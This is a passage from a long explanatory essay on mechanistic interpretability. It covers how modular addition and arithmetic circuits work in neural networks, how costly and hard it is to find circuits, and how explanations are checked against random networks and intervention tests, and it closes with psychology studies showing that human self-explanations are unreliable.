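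A more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as the explained version. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their own models was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so loss falls very slowly as compute increases. By that rule, reducing loss from 2.4 to 2.0 would take about 38 times as much compute. The version that recovered 95% would then match a model trained with less than 3% of the original's compute.

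Real autoencoders have had a similar problem. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that replacing activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's approximations of them raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several such replacements, and their errors can add up.

### A network that adds by rotation

The best case for short explanations comes from a network trained on a much simpler task than predicting text. The task is modular addition, in which totals wrap around to zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 is 37 (150 minus 113).

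Their main network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, with roughly 225,000 weights in all. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those sums first, and much later began to get nearly all the others right.

The method they found inside it works by turning a dial:

1. Give each number a position on a circle, as an angle.
2. Add the angles of the two inputs.
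3. Score every possible answer by how close its own angle is to the total.
4. Do this on several circles at once and add up the scores.

The circles differ in how far each number is from the next. The network mainly used five, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. On the first circle a step is about 44.6 degrees, so after removing whole turns, 100 is at 140 degrees and 50 is at 70 degrees. These angles add up to 210 degrees, the same angle as 37.

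The network doesn't store angles, only their cosines and sines, so it needs a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For this sum, the formula gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine. Each possible answer's score is then the cosine of the angle between it and the total, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an answer on the opposite side of the circle.

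One circle isn't enough because some wrong answers are very close to the right one. On the first circle, 45 is only about 3 degrees from 37. The other circles separate them:

| Circle (size of step) | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

(The real network gives the five circles somewhat different importance.)

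Several tests support this account. For each of the 12,769 sums, the network scores 113 possible answers, which makes about 1.4 million scores in total. A formula with five cosine terms accounts for 95% of their variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single one of the five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the circles from the calculation, the network performed much worse, but when they removed everything else, it performed slightly better. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

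Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the 5% that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise. The formula summarizes 225,000 weights in a few lines, and anyone who understands it can predict what the network will do with a sum that wasn't in its training data.

Training pushed the network towards this method through weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Nanda and colleagues saw the rotation forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still answered new sums poorly. Its answers improved only as weight decay then removed the memorised sums. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from memorising to rotation. This may be one reason Wolfram's grids, which had no pressure to be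 economical, so often ended up with solutions that had no visible plan.

### The same sums by another method

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks often add by a method other than rotation.

The rotation method, called the Clock, adds the angles of the two inputs. The alternative, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, so their halfway point lies at 60 degrees. The halfway point between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every pair that does has its halfway point on this same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the point is on. The method is named for the areas around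 these lines, which look like slices of pizza.

The method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't have. Eleven and 5 also add up to 4, but they are on opposite sides of the clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which is on every line. The formulas for the score of a possible answer c show the difference:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step. The extra factor in the Pizza is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and zero for 11 and 5. Networks make up for the zeros by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 33% of sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, 91% with three, and 100% with all six.

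The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores. But the Clock formula, which describes a method the network doesn't use, accounted for 75%. An explanation can therefore be fairly accurate by this measure and still be wrong about how the network works.

Which method a network learns depends on details such as its width and how much it can use attention. Some networks seem to mix the two methods. Others use neither, and arrange the numbers along a line or a complicated curve that Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Among their networks that answered every sum correctly, only 34% of those with one layer used circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The researchers weakened attention by varying amounts, so these percentages can't be used to estimate what is typical of ordinary networks. Still, even on a task this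 simple, a short explanation of one network may not apply to similar networks.

Other researchers hope to find a shorter explanation that covers all these cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method behind the different solutions, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how training produces the circles in simple two-layer networks.

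### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, without being trained to use a compact method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models seem to use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. The researchers found no general procedure or memorised table.

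For example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether an input is even. Together, such rules could be enough to identify the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 158. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule that favours answers below 165 leaves only 158.

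The researchers needed only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, for each of the four operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further partly because each answer depends on several rules. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules supported the correct answer less strongly.

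This explanation of how the model adds is accurate, but at one line per neuron it would fill about 60 pages, whereas the method children learn fits on one. People could shorten it to "many overlapping rules narrow down the answer", which is true and gives a reasonable idea of how the model works, but nobody could use that sentence to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a much shorter account of some of the same models. They found that the models represent a number from 0 to 99 as a position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this a helix because a circle and a line together make a spiral, and each position on it takes only nine numbers to describe.

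To add 37 and 48, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the circle with ten steps, 37 is at 252 degrees and 48 is at 288. The total is 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with 100 steps, the total is 306 degrees, which is the position of 85. The 100-step circle would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-step circle.

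Researchers tested a nine-number description of how models represent a number. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the description of the right one. The replacement had about 86% as much effect on the answer as the real activations for the right number. In a task that multiplied a number by 1.5, it had only 66% as much, so the description probably leaves out part of how the models represent numbers.

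In GPT-J, an older open model, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found roughly where each step happens. Attention brings the two numbers together, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But like Nanda and colleagues, they couldn't isolate the step that turns two positions into their sum. When they replaced the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model did only about 75% as well as with the real ones.

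The two apparently conflicting accounts may describe the same thing at different levels, although Nikankin and colleagues argue that circles are only part of a more complicated mechanism. A neuron that responds to position on the circle with two steps would detect even numbers, one that responds to the circle with ten steps might detect numbers ending in 8, and one that responds to the largest circle would detect a range. Anthropic's researchers found something similar when an autoencoder split the curve for counting characters into separate features. If the two accounts do describe the same thing, the helix is a shorter but less complete description than the rules. Both accounts also depend on models that treat 158 as one token. A model that processes it digit by digit must do at least some of the calculation differently.

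### A smaller share of more neurons

Sarkar expected explanations to fall further behind as models grow. inneratom-ai's replication of Goodfire's experiment gives some idea of how fast. For each of 23 open models, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and 17 were dense.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was still about 20 times higher. All four dense families showed the same pattern:

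| Family | Weights | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

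At one second per neuron label, reading the labels for a single token would take about four hours in the smallest Gemma model and more than three days in the largest. Reading the largest model's arithmetic at one operation per second would take 1,700 years, so the labels are a huge improvement, but they still take far too long to read.

The numbers don't measure the length of the shortest explanation, though. The researchers kept the most strongly active neurons, which may not be the ones that mattered most. Many neurons could also share one description, as the 433 in the modular addition network do. And to pass the test, an explanation has to cover nearly everything the model does on each token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B because they were explaining only whether the model preferred "is" or "are".

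The 2.9% limit is also less strict than it sounds. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, training a model with a little over half the compute would raise its loss by about that much. A stricter limit would presumably require more neurons. Six of the 23 models are mixtures of experts, which are harder to compare. The larger of two such Granite models also needed more neurons, but mostly because it has more layers.

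### Turning an explanation into a proof

Average loss can hide rare failures, and a wrong explanation can still fit most of the data. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried a much stricter measure. They used explanations of small networks to prove that the networks get at least a certain share of answers right. The length of the proof measures how short the explanation is, and the guaranteed share measures its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach for assessing any explanation of a mechanism.

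The researchers trained 151 networks to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 23 gets about 40 times as much as 20.

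The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the way attention combines numbers. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs built from them, so there are far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs also use the rest of the explanation. For instance, because the head largely ignores small numbers, a proof can treat many of them as one case and assume the worst case for them.

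| Proof | Operations | Reading time at one per second | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 4.5 million years | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 1 year | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 24 days | 70.2% |
| Use it with cruder approximations | 2 million | 24 days | 0.0003% |

Better understanding made shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. The first step made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next made it only 16 times shorter and lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

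The guarantees fell even though the network was just as accurate, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation omits. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors of 0.01, each of which could be positive or negative. If they are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. But unless someone can show why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In the real networks, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual one.

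They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors in a network don't build up. That would limit explanation in a different way from the number of facts a network stores. The large attention effect in these networks has a simple description, but there may be no simple account of why nothing else interferes with it. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of what must happen.

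The results also give the explanation some support, because among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple account more closely. But the networks are tiny, the researchers couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing surprising about the networks from the proofs. Language models have MLP layers, and many layers in which errors could combine.

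### The search for the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, researchers still have to find it. A network with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² possible sets of neurons, a number with 155 digits, so nobody can try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a clever method could avoid most of this search.

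A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the rest are switched off. Finding one below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems, such as many kinds of timetabling, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The search is still hard if the network has only a few layers, or if the circuit only has to be guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

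They also found that a more modest goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy to reach. Such a circuit can produce the output on its own and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so, but it may also contain any number of useless ones. A researcher can find one by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the neuron it needs. With 512 neurons, this takes at most 512 steps.

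Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which remove parts one by one if doing so makes little difference, find circuits of this kind. If so, we can infer from the size of a published circuit only that the smallest one is no larger. The 200 neurons for "is" and "are" might include many that aren't needed.

Unless all those other problems turn out to be easy too, these results rule out an efficient method that works on every possible network, including networks designed to be as confusing as possible. They don't show that the networks people actually train are among the hard cases. Engineers solve large NP-hard problems such as timetabling every day, because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. For a single input, researchers could even translate the search for a circuit into a standard logic problem and use the excellent existing software for it.

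Trained networks could have helpful structure too. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave as expected. That is a fair reason for caution, though poor results from rough methods don't prove better ones would fail. Another option, which OpenAI tried with its sparse models, is to create the structure during training.

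A large circuit can also have a short explanation. In the modular addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons follow the five circles, so counting neurons would make the network look too complicated to explain. Nanda and colleagues found their short explanation by noticing a pattern across the neurons, and the hardness results don't cover that kind of search.

The results are more worrying for explanations meant to hold for all inputs. Researchers can easily check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but even checking it on every possible input is hard in the worst case, because there may be far too many to try. A circuit can therefore match the network on every input tested and still fail on others.

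## How can a decoded explanation be checked?

Researchers could distinguish the Clock method of adding from the Pizza method because they had worked out both. Usually they have only one explanation of a network, and plausible but wrong explanations are easy to find.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and analysed the scan using the standard method of the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, but this was a statistical mistake. If a scan covers 50,000 points, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to respond when nothing is happening, about 50 points will seem to respond by chance.

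Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this experiment because they think research on networks has a similar problem. Their equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong.

One of their tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to see what information they contain. The probes had to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was favourable. They did far better than guessing at every layer, which might suggest that BERT had learned to recognise opinions. The researchers then gave BERT 100 new sets of random weights, trained probes on each version, and calculated

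p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 9 of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the real one, p would be 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.10. Scientists usually want p to be below 0.05, and the real BERT failed this test at every layer.

Random networks can do so well because they scramble every review in the same way. "Wonderful" and "dull" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with favourable reviews. Its success shows that the activations preserve information that was already in the words of the review.

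Trained networks passed some other versions of the test. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on random ones. Méloux and colleagues also used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. Much of this information was present before the first layer, since the numbers the model starts with for each place name accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After layers with random weights, the figure was still 38%. By the final layers, the trained model did significantly better than that, so it had learned something about geography there.

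### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
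- a model with random weights of about the same size as the trained ones
- a similar model that kept the trained starting numbers for each token
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers for a token every time it appeared

The researchers picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge other passages, with a method called fuzzing from the research group EleutherAI. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

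In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's result was close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

The control's failure helps explain why the other versions succeed, since in all of them a token always starts with the same numbers, even if they are random. Suppose the activations are a mixture of two features, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where the d's are their directions. Multiplying this by a table of random weights W gives a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂), which is the same mixture in new directions. An autoencoder can find the new directions as easily as the old ones. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be describing random networks faithfully, because even a random network preserves structure from its input.

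That is a good reply to the claim that the features are imaginary. But it also means a high score doesn't show that training produced them, which is usually what researchers want to know.

Some of the descriptions were also poor. In one random network, a feature was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic description was about individuals or entities with authority over something.

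Heap and colleagues found a better way to tell the networks apart by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is one token's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had high entropy and an accurate description. In the random models, most features still responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds to unrelated tokens would also have high entropy.

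Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and set the autoencoders to look for the correct number of features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

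They also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while keeping some of their parts random. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
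| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers might copy features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now gives Japan as the country for Paris but still gives French as its language.

The mild version still leaves room for a good deal of learning, because its directions can turn by 37 degrees and two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. When the directions couldn't move at all, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The tests therefore reflect some of what autoencoders learn, but they are poor at telling a full set of learned features from a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism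 of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

### When several explanations pass

Comparing a network with random ones can show that training made a difference, but it can't show which of several explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the network still works and concludes that A is the circuit, while another who switches off A concludes that B is. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because both contain one neuron.

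Setting each neuron to 1 in turn while the input is 0 distinguishes the explanations. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation that mentions only B doesn't predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves only the one that includes both neurons.

Finding the experiment that separates the candidates is much harder in larger networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly by themselves. Each of these circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as simple logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", which makes more than 45,000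 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether a neuron stands for "at least one input is 1", a researcher can record its activation when the inputs are 1 and 0, then put that activation into the network when both inputs are 0. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 0 to 1. Such experiments are called interchange interventions, and the swap from Texas to California was similar. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

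Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four didn't noticeably reduce it further.

These tasks allow unusually many explanations. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of a neuron only has to be right about four cases. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which can rule out wrong explanations, and the drop in the number of explanations with several tasks suggests that this helps. Many of the 45,000 explanations probably also differ only in small details. But a large network has far more possible explanations, and nobody has shown that the extra inputs rule them out faster than the extra neurons add them. In a larger network that Méloux and colleagues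 trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the realist view that networks contain explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Others ask only that an explanation be useful for prediction or control. Physicists, for instance, get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that seem to describe different things. The salmon paper replies to realists that even if there is one true algorithm, researchers need evidence that singles it out, and without that evidence they should report all the explanations that fit.

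In practice, the differences between the surviving explanations matter only if they affect something the user plans to do. In the network with two copies of the input, either one-neuron explanation is enough to predict the output. But if someone relied on the explanation with only A and deleted A to remove the ability, the network would still have the ability, because the other neuron carries the same input.

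### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions usually need a further step, because a step of an algorithm may not correspond to any single neuron. Researchers transform the activations, swap part of the result, and transform it back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some entries copied from φ(h′))

Here h is the list of activations for the current input, h′ is the list for another input, and φ is the transformation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such swaps always change the network's answer in the same way they would change the algorithm's. In most studies, φ only rotates the activations.

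*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the test is uninformative if φ can be any reversible transformation, because any network that does a task correctly then matches any algorithm for that task. The possible inputs have to be countable, as texts are. Each layer has to keep enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to every answer, and there have to be enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The information condition is realistic, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard language models almost never give two texts the same internal state.

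If every input produces a unique set of activations, a complicated enough transformation φ can work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their activations, determine the algorithm's output after the swap, and set the activations so that the network produces that output. In that case, φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such transformations by training them. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order the second time or in reverse, and chooses a name accordingly. With a flexible φ, this algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights in 100% of the tests, although those models can't do the task. The theorem assumes that the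 network can do the task, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Restricting φ makes the test informative again. When φ could only rotate the activations, the match improved roughly in step with a model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only after the model was fully trained. Testing on new cases also helps. The flexible version of φ did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, which suggests that it had memorised the names. Researchers can also repeat the search on a random network to see whether it succeeds there too.

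Rotations are the right restriction only if networks store the relevant information in directions. So far, the evidence that they do is fairly good. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody knew of a trained large language model that used a step of an algorithm in any other form, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. The circle for the days of the week isn't an exception, because it lies in a flat plane that a rotation can isolate. But researchers have mostly searched with methods that can find only directions, so they would probably have missed exceptions. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the view that networks store information in directions but can't justify it formally, and recommend deciding case by case.

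### The same neuron on different texts

An explanation may also hold only for the texts on which researchers tested it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's example of a BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the source of the text comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In novels, it responded most strongly to sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

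Researchers asked pairs of judges to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both judges found one in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a particular neuron means something. The typical neuron also had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

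Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Another collection of text occupies a different region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction are a different group of neighbours. Similarly, the northernmost people in Italy mostly speak German and the northernmost people in Norway may mostly fish, but "north" doesn't mean speaking German or fishing.

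This result casts less doubt on recent work on neurons than it seems to, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers that BERT outputs at its final layer. These are more like the individual numbers in the residual stream than neurons in an MLP layer, which may be why random directions did just as well. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also argues that neurons are less prone to the illusion if they consistently promote the same next token and the examples come from several kinds of text.

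Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every explanation on several collections of text, but this may not be enough if they all contain ordinary prose. In November 2026, testingthewaters suggested checking Goodfire's neuron descriptions on much stranger texts. Researchers could invent a small world with random rules, show the model a series of observations from it, and see whether the descriptions still hold while the model predicts what comes next. They could also use "glitch tokens", odd strings such as "solidgoldmagikarp" that make some models behave erratically. The post reports no experiments, so the descriptions might well pass these tests. Until someone runs them, a description's success at predicting a neuron's activity on ordinary text is not evidence that it holds for other kinds of text.

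### From a plausible label to an unseen prediction

Researchers can do much better than look for a plausible label. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A label fits the strongest examples | The examples have nothing in common | The pattern may belong to the texts, or random directions may show patterns as often |
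| The label predicts activity in new text | The label fits only the examples it came from | An untrained network might do as well, and the part may not affect the output |
| Switching the part off harms an ability | The network makes no use of the part | The part may do something general that many abilities need |
| Changing the part produces a particular new answer | The change merely damaged the network | The change may work by a route the network doesn't normally use |
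| The explanation predicts behaviour nobody has seen | Researchers fitted the explanation to known results | Another explanation may make the same prediction |

Goodfire's tests of its neuron descriptions mostly belong in the second row. In the third row, the transistors that only Donkey Kong seemed to need show that a part can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. A part can also matter even if switching it off does no harm, because the network may have a second copy of it, as in the network with neurons A and B.

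A targeted change is more convincing when the researchers decide in advance what to change, as they did in the swap from Texas to California. In the test with Paris and Tokyo, a training procedure instead searched for whichever features would change the right fact, and even partly random autoencoders did well. With enough freedom, such a search may find an unusual route to the answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute about this problem. Critics said that some interventions activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow people to predict and control the network. Both can be right, because an intervention can reliably change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

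The best example of the last kind of test is the successful prediction that OpenAI's sparse model would close very long nested lists wrongly. It is strong evidence because most people would expect a model that closes short lists correctly to do the same with long ones.

The order is only approximate, because a vague prediction about new behaviour may be weaker evidence than a precise intervention. Wherever possible, researchers should also run the same test on random networks. Twenty are enough to bring p below 0.05 if the real network beats them all. Not every study needs to reach the last row. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

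The most informative inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a network adds hours on a clock face using only one circle. It should add 11 and 5 as easily as 1 and 3 if it uses the Clock method, but manage only 1 and 3 if it uses the Pizza method. Testing 11 + 5 can therefore distinguish the two explanations, even though they agree on most other sums.

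## Is human thought explained any more simply?

People who ask why a network gave an answer often want the kind of explanation a person would give, such as "I refused the loan because the income was too low". These explanations are short, but they are a good model for explaining networks only if they are true. Psychologists have tested whether such explanations are true in much the same way that researchers test explanations of networks. They change a possible cause of a decision and check whether the person's explanation reflects the change.

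### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence is in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

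In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean" and "moon" should make people more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

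Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

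Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these situations explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it in anyone, rather than by observing what caused it in them. In support of this, people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as those who had taken part. On this theory, people's accounts are right when the real cause is plausible, so a driver who says "I stopped because the light was changing" is probably correct.

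The studies don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A cue may also be only part of the cause. If word pairs raise the share of people who answer "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give that answer would have given it anyway, and their mother's choice of detergent may really be the reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is about in the stocking study. A shopper might know that she liked the feel of one pair without knowing why she liked it more than an identical one.

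The stocking study also gives a short and accurate explanation of the shoppers' choices, which is that people favoured the pair on the right. This describes a tendency in the group rather than the cause of any one person's choice, but none of the shoppers could have given it. Researchers who decode networks similarly hope to find by experiment what they couldn't learn by asking the networks.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

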